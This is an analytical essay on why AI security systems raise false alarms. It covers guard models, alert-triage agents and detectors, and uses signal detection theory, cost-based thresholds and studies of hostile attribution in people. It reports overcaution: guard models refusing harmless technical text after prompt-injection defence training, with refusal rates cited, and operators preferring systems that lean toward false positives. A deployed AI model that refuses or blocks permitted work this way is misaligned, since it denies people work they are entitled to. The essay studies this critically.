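# Hostile attribution and misplaced alarm thresholds in AI agents trained for security work

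## What hostile attribution and threshold miscalibration mean for a security agent

Hostile attribution bias is psychologists' term for the habit of reading harmful intent into other people's ambiguous behaviour. Threshold miscalibration means setting an alarm to go off at the wrong level of evidence, given how common real threats are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Both ideas apply to security work because AI systems now do much of the routine monitoring, such as screening the text that reaches chatbots, sorting alerts, looking for flaws in code and scanning camera footage for guns. Developers commonly train these systems on examples of attacks, and may penalise a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm. That training could plausibly leave a system suspicious of harmless people or too quick to act. It could also leave a system too trusting or too slow to act, and some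 systems do miss a large share of real attacks.

When an administrator's account logs in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar network address, the person may be on call and working from a hotel, or may be a thief with a stolen password. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection service has a detection for roughly this event. It stores information about each user's past sign-ins and reports a risk when properties such as the network address, location, device or browser are new for that user. For new users, the detection stays off for at least five days while the software learns what is normal for them.

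Human defenders also find it hard to tell intruders from legitimate users. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) warned in a guide written with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies that intruders increasingly use tools already installed on a network, which makes them look much like its administrators. Many organisations have no record of normal behaviour to compare against, and default logs often lack the detail needed to distinguish an intruder from a member of staff.

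Suppose a company sees 1,000 logins like this one in a year, and attackers made ten of them. A system can go wrong in three different ways.

It can hold a false belief. It puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent, when for logins of this kind the right figure is 1 per cent. (For a machine, "belief" need mean no more than the probability or verdict it produces.)

The system can fail to discriminate, giving all 1,000 logins about the same score even though the attackers' logins differ from the others in some respect, perhaps in the commands that follow. No alarm threshold will then catch most of the attackers without also flagging most of the administrators.

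The threshold for acting can also be too low. The system may correctly estimate a 1 per cent chance that this login is malicious and still lock the account, because its designers set it to act at half a per cent. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much a lockout would harm the company compared with a stolen administrator account.

### The vocabulary

A false alarm is a harmless input treated as a threat, and a miss is a threat treated as harmless. The base rate is the share of inputs that are threats, here ten in 1,000. The decision threshold is the probability of threat above which a system flags an input or acts on it.

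Two further terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Discriminability, written d′, measures how well an observer separates threats from harmless inputs, regardless of where the alarm threshold is set. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before raising the alarm, so an observer with a lower criterion raises it more readily. Observers can shift their criterion to suit the payoffs, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) notes, without changing their discriminability.

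*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same scheme to language models' refusals. Refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit, and refusing a safe one counts as a false alarm. A model that starts to refuse more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything, and we can tell which only by checking whether its false alarms have also increased.

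Researchers calculate the criterion from what a system flags, so they cannot tell from it whether the system flags readily because it overestimates the probability of an attack or because it has a low threshold for acting. A system that wrongly puts the probability that the 3 a.m. login is hostile at 40 per cent and acts above 20 per cent will lock the account, and so will a system that rightly puts it at 1 per cent and acts above half a per cent. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to measure the system's probability estimate separately from its action.

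Hostile attribution bias concerns belief. A person or system with this bias judges ambiguous behaviour as intended to harm more often than the evidence, or a suitable comparison group, would warrant. *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)* (Combs, Penn and colleagues, 2007) asks people to imagine, for example, walking past some teenagers in a mall and hearing them start to laugh. Some people conclude that the teenagers are laughing at them. That belief about motive can be wrong even if the person does nothing about it.

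Conversely, an agent can be ready to act without holding a mistaken belief. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) illustrates this with a gamble that offers a 1 per cent chance of winning 10,000 dollars and a 99 per cent chance of losing one dollar. Someone who accepts knows the odds exactly and makes a good bet, even though they will usually lose a dollar. In the paper's model, unequal error costs lower how confident a person needs to be before acting, regardless of how they formed their belief.

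### Two senses of "miscalibrated"

In statistics, a system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About a fifth of the logins it rates at 20 per cent, for example, turn out to be attacks. Calibration is a property of averages, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses, and guarantees little about any single case. If 10 of 1,000 logins are attacks, a system that rates every login at 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which ones are attacks.

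The reverse can also happen. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 44 benchmarks of misbehaviour by language models. These included jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Jev ranked the cases well. On the median benchmark, it scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen harmless case about 89 per cent of the time. But its probabilities were off by a median of 0.168, against a chance level of 0.074, because its average probability differed from the base rate of each benchmark. An operator who flagged everything above 50 per cent would have got poor results on some benchmarks despite the good ranking, usually by flagging too few cases.

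People also call a system miscalibrated when its threshold does not suit the relative harm of false alarms and missed attacks. This is a separate fault, which a system can have even if its probabilities are accurate, though accurate probabilities make the threshold easier to set. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which concerns medical classifiers, notes that with a calibrated score, one knows how to move the threshold when the base rate or the relative harm of the two errors changes. Without calibration, the operator has to find a new threshold by trial on labelled cases. The two faults can also cancel out. If a system doubles every probability and acts at double the proper threshold, it makes the same decisions as a system with neither fault.

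A noisy alarm may also be deliberate. Microsoft wrote in an earlier version of its documentation that it had tuned its detection for suspicious session tokens (the digital passes that keep a user signed in) to be noisier than others at the same risk level. It accepted more false positives to catch stolen tokens that might otherwise go unnoticed. Microsoft now reports that improvements have reduced the noise. Its documentation gives no figure for misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the detection has become better at distinguishing stolen tokens from legitimate ones or just has a higher alarm threshold.

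### Which systems judge intent

Six kinds of system do the work in question, and they differ a good deal in what they look at.

Guard models are classifiers that screen another AI system's inputs or outputs for attacks or harmful content. Some consider a request's purpose, but others rely on vocabulary, which leads to over-defence, meaning they flag harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested language models for the same weakness with innocent technical phrases such as "bypass certificate validation in development environments".

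Vulnerability detectors search software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) defines a detector's false alarm as a reported flaw that matches no known issue and that nobody can confirm by exploiting it.

Anomaly detectors learn what is normal for a user, machine or network and report departures from it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this strategy as treating anything unusual for the subject as suspect. Microsoft's detection for unfamiliar logins works this way.

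Alert-triage agents take over after a detector fires. They decide whether to close the alert or pass it to an analyst for deeper investigation. Recent ones are language models that search the logs for evidence and explain their decision in prose. Many of the alerts are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls "benign triggers". In these cases, the detection rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that workplace, which only local knowledge can show.

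Cyber-defence agents protect a network by acting on it, for example by disconnecting a machine that may be infected. They usually learn through reinforcement learning in a simulator, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Weapon detectors search camera images for the shape of a gun or knife.

Of these, only the systems built on language models can judge intent in anything like the human sense. An alert-triage agent can write that a user is "probably an intruder covering his tracks", and a guard model can be asked what the author of a prompt wants. The others match patterns or objects. An anomaly detector measures how far behaviour departs from the usual, and a vulnerability detector looks for flaws in code, which exist whether or not anyone means to exploit them. A weapon detector that mistakes an umbrella for a rifle has made no judgement about the intent of the person holding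 it. A cyber-defence agent is a less obvious case, since it learns which actions earn reward in which situations and may never form an estimate of motive that anyone could inspect. When such a system raises too many alarms, the fault may be in its discriminability, its probabilities or its threshold. Calling it hostile attribution would wrongly imply that the system had judged someone's motive.

### What would count as evidence

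A high number of false alarms is weak evidence by itself that a system is paranoid, though it is the evidence usually cited. The main reason is that intrusions are rare. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000. The term "false-alarm rate" is therefore easy to misread, since the share of harmless events that a system flags can be tiny while the share of its alarms that are false is very large.

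The other reason is that a missed threat can do much more harm than a false alarm. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) considers an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, while a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should therefore flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds one in a hundred. This rule is correct even though about 99 in 100 flights from noises just above that threshold are unnecessary.

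A system is not trustworthy just because it raises few alarms, since one that never raises an alarm also has no false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising a language-model agent for alert triage, and all of them missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack-related alerts.

A convincing case for bias or for a misplaced threshold needs more than a count, then. What it needs depends on the charge.

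To show hostile attribution, one needs a norm for the ambiguous case, that is, an independent finding about how a reasonable judge would read it. Combs and colleagues established one by writing 25 short scenes and having 200 students rate each from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional). They classed as "ambiguous" the five scenes whose average ratings were closest to the midpoint, between 3.89 and 4.23. The nearest equivalent in security would be experienced analysts rating the same logs with the same context that the machine had. Such norms are scarce, and the official labels in a dataset are an imperfect substitute. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) examined 19 false positives that language models had in common. In four of them, the activity was relevant to security and hard to label with confidence without outside context. Flagging those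 four means a model disagreed with the labels, but it doesn't prove hostile attribution.

Showing that an agent's probabilities are wrong requires knowing the base rate for the right population. In Axelsson's installation, two events in 100,000 are intrusions. In the test set of Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of 1,247 alerts (18 per cent) are attack-related. These figures are compatible because alerts are events that have already passed through one filter. But a level of suspicion that is sensible for alerts would be far too high for raw events, and a test set in which half the cases are attacks is a poor guide to how often a system will be wrong in an office where attacks are rare.

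Judging whether an alarm threshold is misplaced requires weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed attacks. Operators may well prefer more false alarms. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of security operations staff, a majority argued that language models should lean toward false positives, and one participant would leave the final check to humans. That preference is reasonable if each flag takes an analyst a few minutes to check. If the same system can lock accounts or disconnect machines by itself, the same threshold may be far too low.

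Attributing a fault to the training also requires a comparison with the same model before training. Li and Zhao made this comparison for several models trained to resist prompt injection. The original Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 82.7 per cent of a set of difficult attacks and none of 61 harmless technical texts. After a kind of defence training called SecAlign, it refused 26.7 per cent of the attacks and 24.6 per cent of the harmless texts. The sample of harmless texts is small, and 24.6 per cent is only about 15 refusals, but the direction of the change is still informative. A lower threshold would have raised both refusal rates, but the rate for attacks fell, so the training must have damaged the model's ability to tell attacks from harmless text on this test.

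Security training does not always do this. In *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a general decision model on security tasks, and accuracy rose on all 14 tasks at every size. Accuracy alone does not show whether the models learned to discriminate or only moved to a more suitable threshold. Comparisons between different models are even harder to interpret, because the models may differ in much besides their security training. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reports a false-positive rate of 9.7 per cent for a model specialised in security and 15 to 46 per cent for general frontier models.

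## How unequal penalties move a threshold, and when they misplace it

An operator who knows the probability p that a login is hostile can flag it or let it pass. Flagging a harmless login costs C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, and passing a hostile one costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and passing has an average cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever

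p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the best decision threshold. It is 50 per cent when the two mistakes are equally bad, 10 per cent when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1 per cent when it is 99 times as bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule from the principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore be right to act as if the less probable state were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

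McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, a paper on human judgement, point out that the threshold falls most as the penalties first become unequal. Going from equal penalties to nine to one lowers it from 50 to 10 per cent, and going on to 99 to one lowers it only to 1 per cent. For a security system, though, the second step may matter more. Where threats are rare, nearly every event has a probability close to zero of being a threat, so lowering the threshold from 10 to 1 per cent can change many more decisions than lowering it from 50 to 10.

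When the correct action also has a cost, as it usually does, each cost in the formula has to be the wrong action's cost minus the right action's. In Nesse's lion example, the animal uses 100 calories to flee, whether or not the lion is there, and loses 10,000 if it stays put when there is a lion. Fleeing needlessly therefore has a net cost of 100 calories, and failing to flee from a lion has a net cost of 10,000 − 100 = 9,900. The threshold is 100 / (100 + 9,900), or one in a hundred.

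In reinforcement learning, the alarm threshold depends on the rewards for correct decisions as well as the penalties for errors. Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026), in *SA-DRL*, trained a ransomware detector with a penalty of 2 points for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm. They describe this as a cost ratio of four to one, which would put the threshold at 20 per cent. But suppose each correct decision also earns 1 point, as in the symmetric scheme they used for comparison. A miss is then 3 points worse than detecting the ransomware, and a false alarm is 1.5 points worse than passing a harmless program. The ratio becomes two to one, and the threshold rises to 33 per cent.

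Few developers measure the harm done by false alarms and by misses. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* measures both in a simulated plant whose controller relies on three sensors. A false alarm disconnects one sensor, which raised running costs by 1 to 4 per cent in one experiment and by 5 to 13 per cent in another. An undetected false reading from the energy sensor raised them by 62 to 75 per cent in the first experiment and by 33 per cent in the second. With these figures, the formula gives a best threshold of roughly 1 to 6 per cent in the first experiment and 13 to 28 per cent in the second. Undetected false readings from the other two sensors had little effect, so using a single penalty for every miss would have hidden these differences.

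### The same rule in signal detection terms

Suppose a system gives every event a score for how suspicious it looks. The scores of harmless events form a bell curve, the scores of threats form another with the same spread, and the system flags everything above some point. Write H for the share of threats it flags and FA for the share of harmless events it flags. Discriminability and criterion are then

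d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In these units, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and c is the distance of the alarm point from the midpoint between them. Gupta and Tanwisuth use both formulas for refusals. Because z is infinite at 0 and at 1, they adjust the counts slightly when a model refuses none or all of a set, which matters most in small tests.

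To find the best criterion, we need the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given score is for a threat than for a harmless event. Multiplying it by the odds of a threat before anyone looked at the score gives the odds afterwards. The system should flag once those odds exceed C_FA / C_miss, so the likelihood ratio has to reach

β = (P(harmless) / P(threat)) × (C_FA / C_miss).

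With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β gives the best criterion, c = ln β / d′.

If one event in 1,000 is a threat, the penalty for a miss is 100 times that for a false alarm, and d′ is 2, the decision threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. β is 999 × 1/100 = 9.99, its natural logarithm is 2.30, and the best criterion is 1.15. The two formulas above then give z(H) = 1 − 1.15 = −0.15 and z(FA) = −1 − 1.15 = −2.15, so the system catches 44 per cent of threats and flags 1.6 per cent of harmless events.

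The table compares this setting with others over a million events, 1,000 of them threats. Penalties are in units of one false alarm.

| Setting | Threats caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | none | 100,000 |
| Best criterion, d′ = 2 (c = 1.15) | 440 | 15,700 | 2.7% | 71,700 |
| Midpoint, d′ = 2 (c = 0) | 841 | 158,500 | 0.5% | 174,400 |
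| Criterion tuned to a half-and-half set, d′ = 2 (c = −2.30) | over 999 | 902,700 | 0.1% | 902,800 |
| Best criterion, d′ = 4 (c = 0.58) | 923 | 5,000 | 15.6% | 12,700 |

At the best setting for d′ = 2, 97 per cent of the flags are false and the system misses 56 per cent of the threats. Any other threshold would incur a higher penalty, so these figures are not evidence of paranoia or complacency. Discriminability limits this system's performance. Doubling d′ cuts the penalty from about 72,000 to about 13,000, which no change of threshold could do.

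A threshold at the midpoint incurs a higher penalty than never flagging at all, even though it looks neutral. It would be right only if the extra penalty for a miss offset the rarity of threats. The exact figures are illustrative, because real scores seldom form two bell curves, but the rule for the decision threshold does not depend on the shape of the curves.

### A training set with too many threats

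In the fourth row of the table, a developer has set the criterion on a training set in which half the examples are threats. The penalties are unchanged, but β is now 1 × 1/100, and the best criterion for that set is −2.30. In the real stream, this criterion flags 90 per cent of harmless events, and about one flag in 900 marks an actual threat. The total penalty is about nine times that of never flagging.

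The error is in the probabilities, though it looks like the result of a threshold set far too low. The decision threshold is still 1/101, which suits the costs, but a system trained on the balanced set outputs probabilities that are correct for a world in which half of all logins are attacks.

Elkan proved that scores can be corrected for the real frequency of threats by multiplying the reported odds by the real odds of a threat and dividing by the odds in the training set. A score of 50 per cent from the balanced set becomes one in 1,000 in the real stream. A score of 90 per cent becomes 0.9 per cent, still below the roughly 1 per cent needed to justify a flag, so the system should flag only scores above about 91 per cent. Without the correction, it flags anything whose real chance of being hostile is above roughly one in 100,000.

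Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that threats and harmless events each look the same as they did in the training set. Security data often break this assumption. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation of intrusion detectors in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False-alarm rates did not rise similarly, but he suspected that this was only because the harmless traffic in the test was of the same kind as in training. A detector tested this way may raise many more false alarms on unfamiliar harmless behaviour than its results suggest.

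Ferdous and colleagues used a balanced set of 1,000 ransomware samples and 1,000 harmless programs. Their chosen detector missed only 0.8 per cent of the ransomware, and its other scores imply that it flagged about 0.9 per cent of the harmless programs. Both error rates are very low, but on a network where one program in 10,000 was ransomware, the same detector would raise about 90 false alarms for every real one.

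In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that return scores instead of text. Between 44 and 67 per cent of the items in their moderation and safety datasets were threats. They limited the share of threats among the items a system let through, to 5 per cent at the strictest. In a stream where one event in 1,000 is a threat, a system that let everything through would easily meet that limit. A balanced test can therefore make a useless filter look safe, as well as making one that flags too much look precise.

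Scores can be poor estimates of probability even on the data at hand. On the prompt-injection set, the guard model Qwen3Guard ranked attacks above harmless prompts very reliably, but its scores differed from the true frequencies by 47 percentage points on average. Across all the datasets, simple ways of choosing a threshold, such as taking the scores at face value, exceeded the intended risk in about half the cases.

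An operator can set the threshold without using probabilities by choosing it on labelled examples to cap the rate of false alarms or of misses, as Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A cap on the share of harmless events flagged still holds when the base rate changes, but not when harmless events start to look different.

### When training puts the cost into the probability

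Developers often make misses expensive by giving each threat in the training data extra weight, so that one threat counts as much as w harmless examples. Consider all the events whose true chance of being a threat is p. After weighting, the threats among them carry a total weight of wp and the harmless ones a weight of 1 − p. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly will therefore report

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

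With w = 99, the model's output is 50 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent, and 67 per cent when the true chance is 2 per cent.

If the system flags everything above 50 per cent, its actions are exactly right for an operator who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But the score overstates the probability that a login is hostile. It can read "67 per cent likely to be hostile" for a login that would turn out harmless 98 times in 100. Neither an analyst who reads the score nor a language model that uses it as evidence to write up the case can see that unequal penalties inflated it.

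Because the score is already inflated, it is easy to apply the penalty twice. Suppose one engineer trains the model with w = 99, and another, knowing that misses are 99 times as bad as false alarms, sets the alarm at 1 per cent. A reported 1 per cent corresponds to a true chance of about one in 9,800, so the threshold is about a hundred times too low. Either choice would be right on its own. If the training set was also half threats while the real share is one in 1,000, the effective threshold falls to about one in 10 million.

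Elkan worked out how to change the balance of training examples so that a learning method that always decides at 50 per cent acts on a different threshold. For a threshold of 1 per cent, this means keeping one of every 99 harmless examples. He advised against relying on this, arguing that changing the balance had little effect on what the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time learned. He recommended training on the unaltered data and applying the costs when the system decides. For methods that rank cases well but estimate probabilities badly, he suggested trying different thresholds to find the best one.

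Modern neural networks can follow a weighted loss more closely than those older methods, so weighting changes their scores a good deal. This makes Elkan's advice more useful. When the penalties are used to set the threshold and not to train the model, an operator can change the threshold without retraining, and the score can still be read as a probability estimate.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes an alert-triage system built on this principle. A fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. A language model, Gemini 4, examines the rest, but it can close an alert only if it judges it benign with at least 0.9 confidence. If those confidences were calibrated, the rule would escalate every alert with more than a 10 per cent chance of being an attack, which is appropriate if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. All the caution comes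 from the rule, so the model doesn't have to be trained to overestimate the chance of an attack.

Reinforcement learning makes this separation harder. An agent trained only on reward learns to estimate the value of each action, and that estimate combines the chance of an attack with the penalties. An outsider who sees the agent disconnect a machine cannot tell from that action whether the chance of an attack or the penalties led to it.

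### Costs outside the reward

A threshold calculated correctly from the penalties can still be wrong if the penalties omit the harm to someone affected. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the bank earns 2 per cent on a legitimate payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank because it may prevent more fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer. For a payment of 100 dollars, wrongly refusing is 22 dollars worse than approving, and wrongly approving is 120 dollars worse than refusing, so the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud exceeds 15 per cent. If it left out the customer's annoyance, the threshold would fall to 1.6 per cent.

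A bank has some reason to count the annoyance its false alarms cause, because annoyed customers leave. Other false alarms affect people who have no such influence. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse (2005) mentions doctors who order more tests than are good for the patient because a missed disease could bring a lawsuit, and towns that forbid parking beside fire hydrants although the chance that a fire engine needs a particular hydrant on a given day is less than one in 100,000. He suspects that the parking lost over decades is worth far more than the easier access. Similarly, a security team is held responsible for a breach it misses, while much of the harm from a lockout falls on the administrator who can't log in. A reward based on the security team's records would probably understate the harm of false alarms.

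### Feedback that reaches only some cases

Systems also learn from the results of their own decisions, and those results are incomplete. Suppose the system in the worked example processes a million events and analysts investigate only what it flags. They look at about 16,200 events and find 440 attacks. If a developer trained the next version only on those cases, nearly 3 per cent of the training data would be attacks, 27 times the real share, and the data would include no ordinary logins.

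The developer might instead add the unflagged events to the training data and label them harmless. That mislabels 560 real attacks, and the next version learns not to flag the kinds of attacks this one missed. Incomplete feedback can therefore make a system too suspicious or too trusting, depending on what the developer does with the cases nobody checked.

Things get worse if every flag is recorded as an attack without investigation. The apparent base rate is then 1.6 per cent, 16 times too high. A new version set for that base rate would flag about 23 per cent of harmless events, up from 1.6 per cent, and those flags would raise the apparent base rate again. Nesse describes a similar loop in panic disorder, in which people react to a panic attack as though they had met a real danger, and this makes them more prone to further attacks.

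Automatic blocking hides false alarms in another way. After a lockout, no attack follows whether or not the login was hostile, so a false alarm looks just like a prevented attack unless the user complains.

### When people stop believing the alarm

In the example, the best setting produces about 36 false alarms for each real one. Axelsson would consider that hopeless. His argument starts from Bayes' theorem, which gives the share of alarms that are real:

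P(threat | alarm) = P(threat) × H / [P(threat) × H + P(harmless) × FA].

When threats are very rare, the second term in the brackets dominates unless FA is tiny. The false-alarm rate therefore limits a detector's usefulness much more than the share of intrusions it misses. In Axelsson's installation, where two events in 100,000 are intrusions, a detector that flags one harmless event in 100,000 is right in 66 per cent of its alarms if it catches every intrusion, and in 58 per cent if it catches only 70 per cent of them.

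Axelsson wanted at least half of all alarms to be real so that operators would keep trusting them. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in a device that was wrong half the time. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should tamper with an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

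Axelsson's demand and the cost rule conflict only if every false alarm costs the same and every real alarm gets a proper response. If false alarms make people careless, each one also reduces the value of the real alarms. In the worked example, the 440 real alarms are worth 44,000 units and the false ones cost 15,700. If the analysts still spend time on every alarm but wrongly dismiss more than about 64 per cent of the real ones, the company would be better off without the detector. A threshold that doesn't count how quickly people lose trust as a cost will therefore be too low. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times to address this.

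### Whether it can be rational to see threats everywhere

Error management theory, in psychology, attributes some human biases to unequal penalties for different mistakes. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argue that if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful over evolutionary time, natural selection should have produced minds that lean towards the other kind. They compare the mind to a fire alarm, which engineers deliberately design to go off too often. Such a bias may increase the number of mistakes while reducing the total harm they do.

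Haselton and Buss studied sexual interest. They argue that missing a willing partner was a worse error for an ancestral man than a failed approach, so they expect men to overestimate women's interest. In their first study, 217 students rated how much interest behaviours such as smiling at someone at a party showed. Men's ratings averaged 3.70 on a seven-point scale and women's 3.39. But men gave higher ratings whether the person smiling was a woman or a man, so this result doesn't show a bias specific to women. Haselton and Buss acknowledge that nobody can measure intentions directly, which makes it hard to say whose ratings were closer to the truth.

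Nesse's smoke detector principle applies similar reasoning to bodily defences such as fear, pain and coughing. His 2005 paper gives a signal detection example in which danger causes one cue in ten, a missed danger is 1,000 times as harmful as a defensive response, and d′ is 2. An animal with the optimal threshold responds to 91 per cent of harmless cues, and 89 per cent of its responses are unnecessary. If d′ rises to 4, the share of unnecessary responses falls to 65 per cent. Nesse writes that the animal would still respond to as many harmless cues as before, but the 65 per cent figure is possible only if it responds to about 21 per cent of them. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he didn't believe these calculations at first.

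Applying the principle to security without checking the numbers would be a mistake. The best criterion lies on the suspicious side of the midpoint only when β is below 1, that is, when the cost ratio exceeds the odds against a threat. Nesse's animal faces odds of nine to one against danger and a cost ratio of 1,000, so it should be jumpy. In the worked example, the odds are 999 to one and the cost ratio is 100, so the system should demand rather strong evidence. In Axelsson's installation, a miss would have to cost about 50,000 times as much as a false alarm to justify leaning toward suspicion. That ratio is conceivable if a miss means a stolen administrator account and a false alarm takes a minute of an analyst's time, but much less so if a false alarm locks out the company's own staff.

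McKay and Efferson accept that unequal penalties justify acting on weak evidence, which ordinary decision theory already implies, but they object that this gives no reason to believe anything false. Someone can take a good bet at long odds while judging the odds accurately.

We can therefore infer little about an agent's beliefs from its behaviour alone. McKay and Efferson show that a decision-maker can become more cautious by raising the estimated chance of danger, by raising the estimated harm, or by becoming more convinced that one error is worse than the other in the situation at hand. Any combination of these changes can have this effect, even if one of them favours less caution, as long as the others outweigh it. A guard model that refuses an innocent question about passwords might overestimate the chance that the person is a thief, or it might treat a low-stakes chat as if a bank's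 accounts depended on it.

The difference matters to the people under suspicion. In another of McKay and Efferson's examples, an airport guard estimates that 99 per cent of terrorists wear clothes that make them look Muslim, and that 20 per cent of peaceable people do too. The guard therefore searches everyone dressed that way, ignoring the base rate. Even if one traveller in ten were a terrorist, which is far too high, the odds that someone in such clothes was a terrorist would be only 0.55 to 1. A guard who knew the real odds, but searched the same people because a search takes little effort, would behave identically without holding a false belief. The first guard needs better information, while the second needs a fairer account of the harm a search does to the person searched.

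McKay and Efferson allow one case in which a false belief is beneficial. If something prevents an accurate belief, for instance because the necessary brain tissue would use too many resources, an error in the safer direction is better than one in the other direction. A comparable constraint can arise in machines. If a classifier returns only a verdict and its alarm threshold is fixed at 50 per cent, the developer can get the right actions by inflating the scores through weighted training. This justification does not apply where the operator can see the score and choose the threshold.

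McKay and Efferson conclude that an experiment can show a biased belief only if a biased believer and an accurate one would act differently in it. They apply this standard to a study in which people guessed whether the next item in a random sequence would be a hit or a miss. A correct guess paid the same whether it was "hit" or "miss", and so did a wrong one, so unequal costs could not explain why people guessed as if hits came in streaks. The result was still not conclusive, because every way of guessing earns the same on average in a random sequence, so someone who knew the sequence was random had no reason to guess differently.

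## What studies of people show about hostile attribution and alarm thresholds

Psychologists measure hostile attribution by giving people a scenario in which something goes badly for them and the other party's motive is unclear, then asking why it happened. Because the scenario is invented, there is no true motive to compare an answer with, so a single hostile answer does not prove that the person is biased. Researchers therefore compare groups, or check whether people who give more hostile answers also differ in some other way.

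The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which includes the scene with the laughing teenagers, has 15 scenes, of which five are ambiguous, five clearly intentional and five clearly accidental. After each one, people write why the other person acted that way. They rate whether it was on purpose, how angry they would feel and how much they would blame the person, and then write what they would do about it. Two raters score the reason for hostility and the response for aggression, each from 1 to 5, so the questionnaire measures what people believe about a motive separately from what they would do.

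The scoring blurs part of this distinction. Combs and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 322 students and averaged the ratings of intent, anger and blame into one "blame" score because the three were so closely correlated. Students who scored higher on paranoia tended to blame people more in all three kinds of scene, but the correlation was strongest for ambiguous scenes (0.44, against 0.26 for intentional and 0.29 for accidental ones). The hostility scores that raters assigned were reliably linked to paranoia only in the ambiguous scenes.

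The clear-cut scenes help to show whether someone is suspicious or just bad at reading motives. A person who sees malice in obvious accidents may have trouble telling accidents from malice, which is a problem of discriminability. Van Dijk, Orobio De Castro and colleagues (2018) asked in *Was it meant to be mean?* whether a lack of skill at inferring intentions could explain young children's apparent bias.

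Combs, Penn and colleagues (2009), in *Perceptions of hostility by persons with and without persecutory delusions*, compared three groups' hostility scores on the ambiguous scenes. The average was 2.5 for 32 patients with schizophrenia who believed that others meant to harm them, 1.4 for 28 patients with other kinds of delusion, and 1.5 for 50 healthy students. The raters did not know who belonged to which group. The students were about 20 years younger than the patients, but the two patient groups were similar in age and education, so the bias seems to go with persecutory beliefs rather than with delusions in general.

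The 322 students in the earlier study also averaged 2.5, the same as the people with persecutory delusions, most likely because the two teams of raters used the scale differently. A hostility score is therefore informative only when the same raters have scored a comparison group in the same way.

### Where the bias enters

The most influential account of how a hostile reading leads to aggression is the social information processing model, which Crick and Dodge set out in 1994. *Association between free thyroxine and aggression* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of thyroid patients, lists the model's six steps. A scene presented to children in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context* (Dodge, Malone and colleagues, 2015) can illustrate them. In it, a child walking to school in new shoes is bumped from behind into a puddle.

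The child first takes in the cues, such as the force of the bump and whether anyone is laughing. The second step is interpretation, where the child decides whether the bump was an accident, and this is where hostile attribution bias occurs. The child then settles on a goal, such as clean shoes or revenge, thinks of possible responses, chooses one and carries it out.

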